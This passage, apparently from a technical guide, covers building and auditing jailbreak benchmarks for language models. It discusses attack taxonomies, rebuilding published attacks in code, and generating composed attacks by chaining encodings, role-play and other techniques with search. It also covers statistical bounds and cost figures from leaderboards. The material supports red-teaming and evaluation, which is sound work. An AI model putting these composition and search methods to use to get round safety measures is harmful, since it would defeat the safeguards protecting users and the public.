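On those figures, the collection covers 60% of the cells, but more than half of the attacks are in one of the four rows. That row has only five cells, which hold more than three attacks each on average. The other 14 attacks fall in the remaining 15 cells, so they could not fill them all even if each had its own cell. Adding another single-pass attack would increase the count to 31 but probably would not increase coverage.

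An empty cell may simply be a gap in the collection. Fang and colleagues accepted only papers that reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, two public sets of harmful requests. An attack tested only on other data would have been left out, even if it belonged in an empty cell. The builder can check by searching the excluded papers for attacks that fit that pair of labels.

If the search finds nothing, there may be no published attack to find. Most pairs of labels should be possible, because the two labels describe largely separate choices. For example, an attacker could in principle revise any of the carriers after seeing the target's answers. Researchers may not have tried a particular pair, or they may have tried it and had no success worth publishing. A builder who, like MLCommons, doesn't invent attacks has to leave such a cell empty and report it.

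Few pairs look impossible, but some hardly make sense under the definitions. Fang and colleagues describe combined carriers as attacks whose core is selecting and composing techniques. A single pass leaves little room for selection, so the cell for single-pass attacks with combined carriers might stay nearly empty however many papers appear.

The benchmark's rules also exclude other cells. A suite of static attacks cannot revise prompts in response to each target, which excludes an entire row unless the builder runs the search on a development model and freezes the results. The report should name the excluded cells and leave them out of the denominator when calculating coverage. For example, if the rules exclude one row of five cells from a grid of 20, a suite that fills nine of the remaining cells covers 9 of 15, or 60%, of what it set out to test, but only 45% of the full grid.

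The same approach can audit several benchmarks together. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) examines the combined coverage of attack benchmarks using a grid of four targets by six techniques, built from 932 security studies published between 2023 and 2026. Comparing the benchmarks only with one another would miss a cell that they all leave empty, but an external grid can expose it.

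### Unknown families and combined attacks

A taxonomy built from published attacks cannot reveal a family that nobody has published. The stopping rule for the MLCommons tree requires every leaf to contain a real attack, so the finished tree has no empty leaf that might point to an undiscovered family. A suite could cover all seventeen leaves and still miss an entire family. The literature search may have made this worse by excluding sources with too little detail to place clearly, since some of those attacks might not have fit anywhere in the tree.

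Maple and colleagues have a procedure for attacks that don't fit the taxonomy. They describe what is new about the attack, look for others that use the same trick, add a trial branch to the taxonomy and reclassify the collection. They keep the branch only if it makes the taxonomy clearer. Their example is a possible branch for attacks that exploit the limit on how much text a model can take in. MLCommons also plans periodic reviews of the taxonomy. But all of this starts after somebody has seen the attack, and the search for similar cases may delay the new branch while the first example is already in use.

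Iyer and colleagues add classes to their taxonomy before anyone has demonstrated an attack that belongs in them. Of its 507 leaves, 401 come from published studies. The other 106, about a fifth, come from threat modelling, in which analysts work through a system and ask how someone could abuse each part. Iyer and colleagues used STRIDE, a checklist from conventional software security that covers threats such as impersonation and tampering. This partly answers the objection that a taxonomy can include only known attacks, but a checklist written for ordinary software may not prompt anyone to think of a weakness peculiar to language models. The benchmark also can't test a leaf that has no attack.

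A builder can estimate how often new attacks fall outside the taxonomy by freezing it and then trying to place the next 50 published attacks. If 6% of new attacks fitted no category, the chance that all 50 would fit would be $0.94^{50}$, or about 4.5%. Placing all 50 would therefore be good evidence that the true rate is below roughly 6%, assuming that the 50 are typical of later publications. It would not be evidence about attacks that their inventors keep secret, so the builder can defensibly claim only that the suite covers a stated share of known mechanisms as of a stated date.

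Combined attacks pose a different problem because their parts are already known. One attack in *JailbreakRadar* combines an encoding with instructions about the response's opening and style. Chu and colleagues classify it as obfuscation, while Fang and colleagues' definitions would place it with the combined carriers. In version 0.7, it has a leaf only if one of its techniques clearly dominates, because Maple and colleagues leave prompts without a dominant mechanism for a later extension. A suite could therefore cover every leaf without testing any evenly balanced combination.

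Giving every combination its own leaf would soon become unmanageable. Seventeen leaves produce 136 possible pairs, or 272 if order matters, and combinations of three techniques would add more. *Jailbreak Foundry* uses a single class for all combinations, which keeps the scheme small but puts attacks with nothing in common under the same label.

A workable compromise is to record every technique an attack uses and name one as primary only where the evidence supports it. The builder can then calculate leaf coverage from the attacks with a primary technique and publish a separate list of the pairs of techniques the suite has tested. Attacks with no primary technique would appear only in that list, so they wouldn't inflate the coverage figure.

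## Turning a published attack into a repeatable test

Once a builder has decided which attacks a suite needs, someone has to write the code that runs them, and the name of an attack doesn't settle what that code should do. Chouldechova and colleagues define a jailbreaking method as a process that takes three inputs and produces a set of prompt transformations:

$$\mathcal{T}: (L_0, D_0, J_0) \mapsto \{\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K\}$$

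Here $L_0$ is the development model, $D_0$ is the set of requests used to build the attack, and $J_0$ is the judge that scored the attempts. The attack's name refers to the process $\mathcal{T}$, but a benchmark runs the transformations that $\mathcal{T}$ produces. Two teams that start from different models, requests or judges can get different prompts, and very different success rates, for an attack with the same name.

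### What the name leaves open

Most attacks also have settings of their own. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* covers nine configurations of an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request. Their success rates on Mistral 7B Instruct ranged from 17% to 69%. Across 36 configurations of a cipher-based attack, the success rate on the same model ranged from 0% to 81%. In one part of that range, raising one parameter from one to two cut the success rate from 28% to zero. A benchmark builder who had to guess that parameter could easily choose a value at which the attack never works.

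The choice of judge can matter even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested a translation attack on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. The attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests when the judge only searched for refusal phrases, on 62.7% when the judge was a trained classifier, and on 2.7% when Qwen3 30B graded how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read 50 Vicuna responses and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

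They also reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing how many responses each could draw. A rewriting attack with up to 25 responses per request beat a nested-fiction attack with one response by 32 percentage points. When both could draw at most five responses, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

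Even careful authors can omit details needed to reproduce their scores. Nguyen and colleagues' Qwen3 judge rates each answer from 1 to 5 on two qualities and converts the ratings to a single score between 0 and 1. The thesis behind the study omits this conversion from its equation. Under the published conversion, an answer rated 3 on both qualities scores exactly 0.5, just too low to count as a success. A reader who instead divided the total by ten would get 0.6 and count the same answer as a success.

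### How Jailbreak Foundry rebuilds an attack

Jailbreak Foundry automates turning a paper into running code. Fang and colleagues divide the job among three AI agents, with Gemini 3 Pro as planner, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as coder and GPT-5.1 Codex as auditor.

1. The system converts the paper to plain text and fetches the authors' code, if they released any that runs.
2. The planner reads the whole paper, including the appendices, and writes a specification. This lists the steps in order, the prompts, the parameters with their default values, and the rule for stopping. Where the paper is ambiguous, the planner consults the authors' code.
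3. The coder turns the specification into a module for a shared framework, which already handles calls to models, logging and scoring. It runs the module on at least one example and fixes any crashes.
4. The auditor compares the module with the specification line by line, without running it. A missing step, a wrong parameter or an undocumented change in behaviour is enough for rejection.
5. The coder revises the module and the auditor checks it again, up to a fixed number of rounds. When the rounds run out, the module goes forward even if the auditor still objects.
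6. The system runs the module on the paper's own dataset and target model, with the paper's judge where possible, and subtracts the published success rate from the new one. If the result falls more than 10 points short, another agent gets one attempt at a repair. The system keeps the repaired version if it does at least as well.

The whole process took 28.2 minutes per attack on average, which is fast enough to help keep a suite current.

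The auditor treats the specification as the highest authority, so it may approve code that faithfully implements the planner's misreading of the paper. This could explain why Fang and colleagues found that changing the planner model reduced one attack's success rate far more than removing the planner did. The complex multi-turn attack succeeded on GPT-4o every time with the original planner, 94% of the time with no planner, and 46% of the time with Kimi K2.5 as the planner.

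### How close the rebuilt attacks came

Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks, 22 with the original authors' code and eight from the papers alone. All but two of the comparisons used GPT-4 or GPT-4o as the target. The rebuilt attacks scored an average of 0.26 percentage points above the published rates, and individual differences ranged from −16 to +20 points.

A mean this close to zero says little about any single attack, because an attack that scores 20 points too high cancels one that scores 20 points too low. The mean absolute deviation ignores the signs, and Fang and colleagues put it at 5.7 points. Six of the 30 attacks missed the published rate by more than 10 points. Splitting the results by whether the authors' code was available also reveals a pattern that the overall mean conceals:

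| Source for the rebuilt attack | Attacks | Mean deviation (points) | Mean absolute deviation (points) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and authors' code | 22 | +2.0 | 6.2 | −16.0 to +20.0 |
| Paper alone | 8 | −4.5 | 5.2 | −11.8 to +2.0 |
| All | 30 | +0.3 | 5.9 | −16.0 to +20.0 |

These figures use deviations recalculated from the two success rates. The overall absolute figure is slightly higher than the published 5.7 because three of the printed deviations don't match the rates beside them.

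The attacks rebuilt from papers alone tended to be too weak. The table can't show that missing code was the reason, because the two groups contain different attacks, but Fang and colleagues tested this directly by rebuilding five attacks both with and without the authors' code. Mean success was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code. The code added about 5 to 49 percentage points, depending on the attack, and helped most with attacks that had many steps and unstated defaults. The five included the attacks with the largest gains over their published rates, so the average benefit across all attacks with code is probably smaller.

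The published mean for those five attacks was 77.0%. The versions built without code scored about 10 points below it, and those built with code scored about 9 points above. One attack rose from 68% to 88%, partly because the new version retried more reliably when a generation failed. A builder might welcome the stronger attack, but its score is no longer evidence about the attack in the paper.

The repair step also raises the mean, because it corrects only attacks that fall short. It reduced the average shortfall of the six repaired attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without those repairs, the mean for all 30 attacks would have been about −1.5 points instead of +0.26.

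Some of the remaining deviation may be chance. If an attack truly succeeds 80% of the time, a test on 50 requests will miss that figure by 6 points or more in roughly a third of runs. Changing the judge also adds differences. Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge three attacks that people had originally judged.

A matching success rate doesn't prove that a module works the same way as the original code, so Fang and colleagues also compared four modules with the original code by hand, on eight criteria such as control flow and stopping rules. All four passed, with scores from 12 to 16 out of 16. One of them had a success rate 13.5 points above the published one, which shows that a faithful module can still produce a different result. Fang and colleagues describe these comparisons as spot checks, so for most of the 30 attacks the evidence of fidelity is the success rate and the auditor's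 reading.

The effect of an error in one attack's score depends on whether a benchmark reports an overall rate or a rate for each category. If one of eleven equally weighted attacks scores 16 points too low, the overall rate falls by about 1.5 points, but the rate for its category falls by the full 16 if it is the only attack in that category.

### How MLCommons chooses a configuration

Jailbreak Foundry is meant to match a published result, whereas MLCommons keeps the configurations of each attack that work best on its three development models. Maple and colleagues took the candidate configurations from each attack's original documentation, and both human reviewers and language models judged the responses. The scored benchmark excludes the development seeds, of which there were about 15, usually one for each hazard.

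Fifteen seeds on three models give 45 responses for each configuration, assuming one response per seed. That is a small sample for choosing the best one. Suppose nine configurations all have a true success rate of 40%. If the trials are independent, the highest-scoring one will score about 51% on average, by luck. Such luck may have led the builder to discard a better configuration, but it doesn't inflate the published results, because the benchmark runs the chosen configuration on 264 new seeds.

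Choosing the maximum also makes the attack stronger than a typical version of itself. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* proposes a measure of the difference:

$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

The initials stand for Variant Sensitivity Measure. A value of 0 means that every configuration works equally well, and a value near 1 means that the best one works far better than average. The cipher-based attack on Mistral 7B Instruct had a best rate of 81% and a mean of 15.9%, so its value was 0.80. A builder who publishes this value shows readers how much of an attack's strength came from the choice of settings.

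Some transformations produce broken prompts, such as a garbled encoding or a model's rewrite that includes only half the request. If the builder leaves these prompts in the benchmark, the target model's harmless replies count as successful defences. An attack that works on 30% of valid prompts would score 24% if a fifth of its prompts were broken. MLCommons replaces broken prompts with valid ones from a different attack in the same category.

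This keeps every category at full size but changes its contents. If one attack tends to fail on longer seeds, those seeds go to another attack, and the two are no longer tested on the same requests. Maple and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing short, direct seeds that should transform consistently. Publishing the number of replacements in each category would show how much of the problem remains.

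### Why development models can't also be targets

An attack might have two configurations, one that succeeds 50% of the time on model X and 30% on an equally robust model Y, and another that does the reverse. A builder who tunes the attack on X will choose the first configuration and report that X is weaker. Tuning on Y would produce the opposite ranking.

New seeds correct for luck with particular prompts, but they don't remove this bias, because the first configuration really does work better on X and will continue to do so on any similar set of requests. The only remedy is to test models that were not used to build or tune the attack.

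MLCommons has a rule to this effect, but Qwen 2.5 7B was used both to help write one attack's prompts and as a target. The two versions share the same trained weights, although the target runs at lower numerical precision and under another name. For v1.1, MLCommons plans to check targets against a record of the models used in building attacks and in judging, and to compare weights instead of names.

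MLCommons published an upper bound of 6 points for an overall rate of 40%, but it covers only that one attack. Using Qwen to help choose configurations could have had a larger effect. If it raised the success rate of each of the other ten attacks on Qwen by 10 points, the overall rate would be about 9 points too high. MLCommons could estimate the effect by choosing the configurations again using only Gemma 2 and DeepSeek-R1, then rerunning Qwen on any attacks whose configuration changed.

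The bias can also spread to other models through the grades. MLCommons grades each model by dividing its rate of harmful responses by the rate of a reference model, the second-best of the smaller models on plain seeds. If the reference were a development model, its inflated rate under attack would make every other model's grade look better. Qwen is one of only three smaller models in v1.0, so the benchmark should also exclude development models from serving as the reference.

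A complete list of exclusions would probably be longer than three models, because Maple and colleagues also refined attack configurations using human-labelled responses from twelve models. Any of those twelve that later became a target would raise the same concern.

### Before reading a low score as robustness

Suppose a cipher-based attack succeeded 80% of the time in its paper, but the benchmark builder's version succeeds only 5% of the time on a new target. The target may be robust, but the builder must first rule out several other explanations.

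The easiest check is to read the transformed prompts and confirm that each one still contains the whole request in a recoverable form. The builder then runs the attack on the model from the original paper, with the original judge and number of tries. If the attack reaches roughly 80% there, the code probably works. If it falls short, comparing the code with the original may still not reveal the cause. One rewriting attack had a published success rate of 72% on GPT-4.1, but Fang and colleagues could reach only 56%, even though the core logic of their code matched the original. They suspected that differences in message formatting and the limit on response length caused the gap.

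The builder next checks whether the target can decode the cipher by applying it to harmless requests and reading the answers. If the target replies with nonsense, it can't decode the cipher, so its low score reflects a lack of ability, and a more capable successor might be easier to break. If it refuses even harmless requests, it may have learned to recognise the cipher itself, in which case the low score reflects a real defence, though one that might not work against a different disguise.

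A person should also read a sample of the responses that the judge labeled safe. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, a trained classifier counted no successes for the nested-fiction attack in 150 trials on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, while the Qwen3 judge counted 56. Without human labels, nobody can tell which judge was more accurate, but a benchmark builder who had used only the classifier might have concluded that all three models were immune to the attack.

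If the attack passes these checks, the builder should repeat the run and try other configurations. The builder has to tune the configuration on development models, because tuning on the target would make it a development model too. Repeated runs matter because a prompt that works once may fail the next time. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found in *The Great Pretender* that success rates dropped by up to 30 points when a prompt had to succeed on more than one attempt. The builder therefore has to state whether a success means that the prompt worked once or repeatedly.

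Finally, the sample has to be large enough to support a low estimate of the attack's success rate. If an attack fails on all of 15 independent seeds, its true success rate could still be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level. If it fails on all of 264 seeds, that limit falls to about 1.1%.

If an attack fails the checks on its code, prompts or judge, the builder should list it in the results as "not reproduced" and leave it out of the average. Entering it as a zero would make every model look safer because of a fault in the test.

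## Generating attacks by combining techniques

A builder who has implemented several techniques in code can combine them, for example by placing an encoded request inside a role-play. MLCommons leaves evenly balanced combinations for a later version, but attackers can use them now. Timm and colleagues advise developers to test combinations because combining techniques often makes jailbreaks more effective.

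A generator automates the combining. Each technique becomes a function that takes a text and returns an altered text, with parameters such as the choice of encoding. The output of one function can be the input of the next, so a composed attack on a seed prompt $P$ is a chain:

$$\tau(P) = f_k(\dots f_2(f_1(P)))$$

The builder supplies a library of techniques, rules for combining them and a rule for sampling. The generator then draws as many attacks as the budget allows, so the builder does not need to list every attack.

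### How large the space is

FAR.AI's leaderboard uses 67 techniques. The number of ordered sequences of three different techniques is

$$67 \times 66 \times 65 = 287{,}430$$

Running all of these sequences on the 264 MLCommons seeds would take about 76 million queries for each target model, even with only one setting per technique. Three settings per technique would give about 7.8 million sequences to run on each seed.

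Most of the 287,430 sequences aren't worth running. Timm and colleagues give each technique one of four roles. The 23 core strategies carry the harmful request and can work alone. The 21 augmentations add elements such as a persona or a claim of authority. The 17 transforms change the form of the text, and the six follow-ups are scripted second messages. An attack has one core strategy, any compatible set of augmentations, at most one transform and at most one follow-up.

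Many sequences of three break these rules because they contain no core strategy or more than one. Many others differ only in order, which doesn't matter if one technique changes the system prompt and another adds a follow-up. If each role fixes a technique's place in the attack, only 18,285 distinct three-technique attacks remain, or 6.4% of the original count.

Timm and colleagues allow only one transform because chains of them tend to produce prompts that the target can't parse. Such prompts would make a target look safer than it is, as would the broken prompts that MLCommons replaces. A more capable model that could read the garbled prompts might then look less robust than a weaker one that couldn't.

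The number of valid attacks remains huge even with these rules, because an attack may contain far more than three techniques. The 21 augmentations alone have $2^{21}$ subsets, or about 2.1 million. Timm and colleagues put the total in the hundreds of millions, so they had to sample.

### h4rm3l, a language for composed attacks

*H4RM3L* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) had already turned this idea into a small programming language, in which a program is a Python expression that chains transformations of a prompt. Most of the transformations do one recognisable thing, such as translating the request or rewriting it persuasively. Two are generic. One adds any text the programmer chooses before or after the request, and the other runs arbitrary code on it. The language can therefore express any function from text to text, and in principle any black-box text attack.

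Doumbouya and colleagues searched for effective programs by repeating four steps against one target at a time:

1. The search software picks 15 example programs from a pool, which at first contains 22 known attacks.
2. A second language model reads the examples and proposes 20 new programs.
3. The software applies each valid program to five harmful requests, sends the results to the target, and has GPT-4 judge the responses.
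4. Programs that score above the pool's average join the pool.

The first step uses a bandit method, named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines has to divide their time between the one that has paid best so far and others that they have barely tried. In h4rm3l, an example with success rate $s$ receives a random priority in round $t$, drawn from the distribution

$$\text{Beta}\big(\lambda t s,\ \lambda t(1-s)\big)$$

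The priority has mean $s$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{s(1-s)/(\lambda t+1)}$, which shrinks over the rounds at a rate controlled by the constant $\lambda$. For an example that succeeds 60% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.35 when $\lambda t$ is 1 and 0.05 when it is 99. Weak examples therefore have a fair chance of being selected early on, while later rounds mostly build on examples that have worked.

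Against GPT-4o, the 20 best attacks found this way averaged over 80% success by the tenth round. When Doumbouya and colleagues restricted the search to the two generic building blocks, the average was still below 70% after 80 rounds, even though those two blocks can express everything the others can. The search depended heavily on useful techniques that people had already packaged as building blocks.

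### What the h4rm3l researchers measured

The searches produced 15,891 new attacks against six models from 2023–24, and 2,656 of these had an estimated success rate of at least 40%. The estimates are rough because each is based on five requests. An attack with a true success rate of 20% would score 40% or more in about a quarter of such tests.

Doumbouya and colleagues therefore retested the ten best attacks for each model, along with the 22 known ones, on 50 requests. The rates given below for known attacks are calculated from the margins they published.

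| Target model | Best known attack | Best generated attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58% | 90% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 82% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 44% |

The two Claude rows aren't comparable with the rest because Anthropic noticed the harmful content during the searches and added safety filters to the researchers' account before the retest.

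The judge's errors also make the rates uncertain. By the consensus of human annotators, 28% of the responses it labelled harmful were not. A search that optimises for the judge's verdicts will tend to collect attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes, and retesting with the same judge can't remove them. JailbreakBench keeps its judge away from attack builders for this reason.

Programs with more building blocks had higher success rates on average, across 10,460 generated attacks. This fits the view that combining techniques strengthens an attack, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because the search favoured extending programs that already worked.

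### Comparing models with attacks tuned on one of them

Doumbouya and colleagues found that the best attacks on one model were rarely as effective on another. The ten attacks tuned on Llama 3 70B did not transfer to Llama 3 8B, a smaller model from the same developer. Because the search can try thousands of programs and keep those that fit one model's weaknesses, using a development model as a target is likely to bias results more than it would when a builder picks between a few configurations.

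Suppose six models are equally robust, and each is jailbroken by 80% of the attacks tuned on it and 30% of the attacks tuned on any other model. If a benchmark used only attacks tuned on model A, the attack success rate would be 80% for A and 30% for the other five. If it included the same number of attacks tuned on each of the six, as the h4rm3l benchmark does, the rate would be about 38% for every model.

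Adding a seventh model upsets this balance. If it is just as robust as the others, it will score 30% and appear to be an improvement, because nobody has tuned any attacks on it. Related models can upset the balance too. Attacks tuned on one OpenAI or Anthropic model partly transferred to the other model from the same developer. If that transfer were complete in the example, two related models would each face two sets of well-fitted attacks and score 47%, while an unrelated model would stay at 38%.

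A builder can tune attacks on development models that never appear as targets, which is fairer but produces weaker attacks. Or they can run a new search against every target with the same budget and compare how hard each one was to break. In 2024, the h4rm3l search needed fewer than ten rounds for its best attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to average 80% success, but more than 60 rounds on Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B. This comparison treats old and new targets alike, but it depends on the search method, since a different starting pool might have broken Llama 3 8B sooner.

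### How FAR.AI built its leaderboard

Timm and colleagues tested every model on the same 1,500 attacks, which they fixed in advance. A program assembled 1,000 of them by choosing the augmentations, transform and follow-up at random. One experienced red-teamer specified the other 500, using techniques that had tended to work in practice and leaving out those expected to do badly. Both pools cover the 23 core strategies about evenly, with roughly 43 random attacks and 22 expert ones per strategy.

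The full set of 360 harmful requests has 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Testing every attack on every request would take 540,000 queries per model, so Timm and colleagues eliminated weak attacks in stages.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 different ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

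An attack that passes the third stage in any domain counts as a universal jailbreak. The required 54 successes are exactly 75%, but the definition elsewhere in the same document is "greater than 75%", which would require 55. Davies uses the term more broadly, for a method that keeps working through the many interactions a harmful project requires.

These were the results in July 2026:

| Model | Random attacks (of 1,000) | Expert-guided attacks (of 500) | Average cost of finding one at random |
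|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,200 |

Random attacks clearly work more often on Grok 4.5 than on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 95% interval for the share that work is 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini.

The totals across domains don't show that Grok and Gemini did as well as the two leaders in biology, where the random attacks produced no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. All four services also blocked most plain biology requests before the model generated anything, so the leaderboard measures these outer filters as well as the models' own training.

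The expert's attacks succeeded 77% of the time on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is 12 and 26 times the random pool's rates. To find out why, Timm and colleagues calculated each technique's lift, the success rate of random attacks that include it minus the rate of those that don't. The five techniques that the expert favoured most, relative to the random pool, all had positive lift. Five that appeared only in the random pool had negligible or negative lift.

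Across the two weaker models and five domains, the random and expert success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more efficiently and did not find new ones. The correlation supports this at the level of domains, but two attacks can succeed in the same domain for different reasons.

### What "none found" means

If a share $p$ of the sampled distribution consists of working universal jailbreaks, the probability that 1,000 independent draws all fail is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound:

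$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.0030$$

None of the 1,000 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.3% for each model. If the true rate were higher, 1,000 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

The bound applies to each domain separately, because Timm and colleagues ran every attack in all five. If they had divided the 1,000 draws evenly among the domains, each would have had 200 draws and a bound of about 1.5%. But the five results aren't independent evidence, because the domains share the same attacks.

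Spreading the draws evenly over the core strategies does not weaken the overall bound, but the bound for any one strategy is much looser. With about 43 draws per strategy and no successes, up to 6.7% of the attacks built on that strategy could still work.

The bound also applies only to the distribution the generator samples from. Suppose a generator tosses a fair coin for each of 21 augmentations. The average attack will contain ten or eleven, and only about one draw in 9,000 will contain two or fewer. A sample of 1,000 would probably include no such simple attack, so the bound would provide almost no information about them. A builder can avoid this by choosing the number of augmentations first and then which ones to include.

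If the space contains 100 million attacks and each is equally likely to be drawn, the 0.3% bound still allows 300,000 that work, and an attacker needs only one. Those attacks could also be concentrated in part of the space. On Grok 4.5, someone with experience found a part where attacks worked 12 times as often as in the random sample.

The same calculation doesn't work for the expert-guided attacks. Putting 500 failures into the formula would give 0.6%, but that figure wouldn't describe any defined population of attacks, because the red-teamer didn't draw them at random from one. The red-teamer also reused the same favoured techniques throughout, so the results aren't independent. The failures are still informative because 385 of the 500 attacks that failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol worked on Grok 4.5.

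These results depend on the automated judge detecting jailbreaks. In a check against 600 human-labelled responses, it missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks. If it missed that share of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail the final stage. Too many attacks passed on Grok for the errors to be spread that evenly, and the judge may well catch the most complete answers more often. But every true jailbreak in the labelled sample came from Grok 4.3 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the miss rate on Claude and GPT models is unknown, and the 0.3% bound covers only jailbreaks that the judge would have detected.

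### How to read the cost figures

The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) compares $58 for Grok 4.5 with more than $14,200 for the two strongest models. These amounts come from different calculations. Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 average by dividing what they had spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found.

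The $14,200 estimate assumes an attacker who needs only one reliable attack. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails more than half of them, and tests the survivors on about 100 requests until one proves reliable. The calculation raises the cost when the successful attacks are close copies of one another, as measured by the share of techniques they have in common. For models on which no attack succeeded, it assumes that the pool contained three successful attacks, the most that is consistent with finding none at the 95% confidence level.

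Using the second method for every model gives a smaller gap. The median-domain cost is then $164 for Grok 4.5 and $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the strongest models cost at least 87 times as much to jailbreak as Grok and 36 times as much as Gemini. The order of the models is the same, but the order of the domains can change. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an average of $24 for cyber on Grok 4.5, which makes it that model's cheapest domain. The second method gives $206, which makes cyber the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok was jailbroken. If many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-copies, the correction for duplicates would help to explain the reversal. Some of the 448 jailbreaks counted for Grok 4.5 in the press release may likewise be near-copies, so they shouldn't be read as 448 separate weaknesses.

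The $14,200 is also an expected cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If exactly 0.3% of attacks worked, someone drawing at random would have a 26% chance of finding a working one within the first 100. All the figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone else the figures indicate relative difficulty, not a price.

### Choosing between random draws, experts and search

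| Method | Comparability | Strength | Cost for each new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | High: every model faces the same sample from a stated distribution | Low: 6.3% of attacks were universal on Grok 4.5 and 1.8% on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40,000 queries for the first stage of 1,000 attacks |
| Expert composition | Fairly high: the attacks are the same, but one person's experience shaped them | High: 77% and 46% on the same two models | 20,000 queries for the first stage of 500 attacks, after skilled work to write them |
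| Optimised search | Low for the attacks, which differ by target; better for the effort needed | Potentially the highest, especially on well-defended models | Up to 100 queries a round in h4rm3l, with an unknown number of rounds |

The random pool should carry the most weight in ranking models. It supports confidence intervals, and because its techniques vary independently, it also shows which of them contribute to attack success. However, people still selected the 67 techniques. If developers have defended against those techniques more thoroughly than others, random combinations of them will make the models look too strong.

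A random pool alone may be too weak to separate good models from very good ones, so the builder also needs expert attacks. But an expert who learned mostly on one developer's models may bias the pool. Timm and colleagues didn't optimise their expert attacks for any model or domain, but a single red-teamer wrote them all. Using several red-teamers with different experience would reduce the risk. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for instance, takes its attacks from public red-teaming competitions.

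Human testers also often miss unnatural inputs that work well and that automated attacks with access to a model's internals can find, according to *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025). Timm and colleagues deferred such searches partly because of the resources they require, but those depend on what the search is for. Sixty rounds of h4rm3l need at most 6,000 queries to the target, far fewer than the first stage of the random pool, because h4rm3l searches for a reusable attack instead of a new prompt for every request. Finding attacks on today's strongest models would presumably take many more rounds than it did for Llama 3 8B in 2024.

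It makes sense to run the random and expert pools on every model first, then spend the search budget on the models that neither pool breaks. The builder should report the search results separately. If a search eventually broke GPT-5.6 Sol, adding that success to the model's total would penalise it for an attack never tried on Grok 4.5.

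## How the choice of attacks changes which model looks robust

Suppose a builder tests two models with three families of attack: role-play, encodings, and structured formats such as data files. For simplicity, all the attacks in a family have the same success rate on a given model.

| Family | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 40% | 15% |
| Encoding | 5% | 30% |
| Structured format | 10% | 30% |

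The same test results can make either model A or model B look safer, depending on how the builder combines them. The suite has six role-play attacks and one attack from each of the other two families. The average attack success rate over all eight attacks is 31.9% for A and 18.8% for B, so B looks safer. If the builder weights the three families equally, A scores 18.3% and B scores 25%, so A looks safer. Ranking the models by their worst family puts B ahead again, at 30% against 40% for A.

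With one attack per family, A has the better plain average. Adding a second role-play attack is enough to reverse the order, with averages of 23.8% for A and 22.5% for B. If the other two families share the remaining weight equally, B looks safer whenever role-play makes up more than about 47% of the score.

### Ways of combining the results

If $r_a$ is a model's success rate under attack $a$, $\bar r_f$ its average rate in family $f$, $K$ the number of attacks and $F$ the number of families, the three scores are:

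$$\text{plain mean} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_a r_a \qquad \text{family mean} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_f \bar r_f \qquad \text{worst family} = \max_f \bar r_f$$

The plain mean weights each attack family by the number of attacks it has in the suite. This makes sense only if the builder chose those numbers deliberately, for example to match how often real attackers use each family.

The family mean avoids this problem but depends on how the taxonomy groups attacks into families. If the builder merges encodings and structured formats into one family, A scores 23.8% and B scores 22.5%, so B again looks more robust. The MLCommons taxonomy puts encodings and structured wrappers in separate categories of the same family, so weighting its categories equally would favour A, while weighting its families equally would favour B.

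The attack success rate in a model's worst family is the natural score if attackers will find whatever works best, but it tends to be too high because it is the highest of several noisy measurements. If a model's true rate is 15% in each of seven families, and each family is tested on 38 prompts, the highest of the seven results will average about 23%. A finer taxonomy increases this bias because it produces more families with fewer prompts in each.

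An attacker can also try every attack on the same request. The per-prompt union counts a seed prompt as broken if at least one attack succeeds on it:

$$U = \frac{\left|\bigcup_a S_a\right|}{|P|}$$

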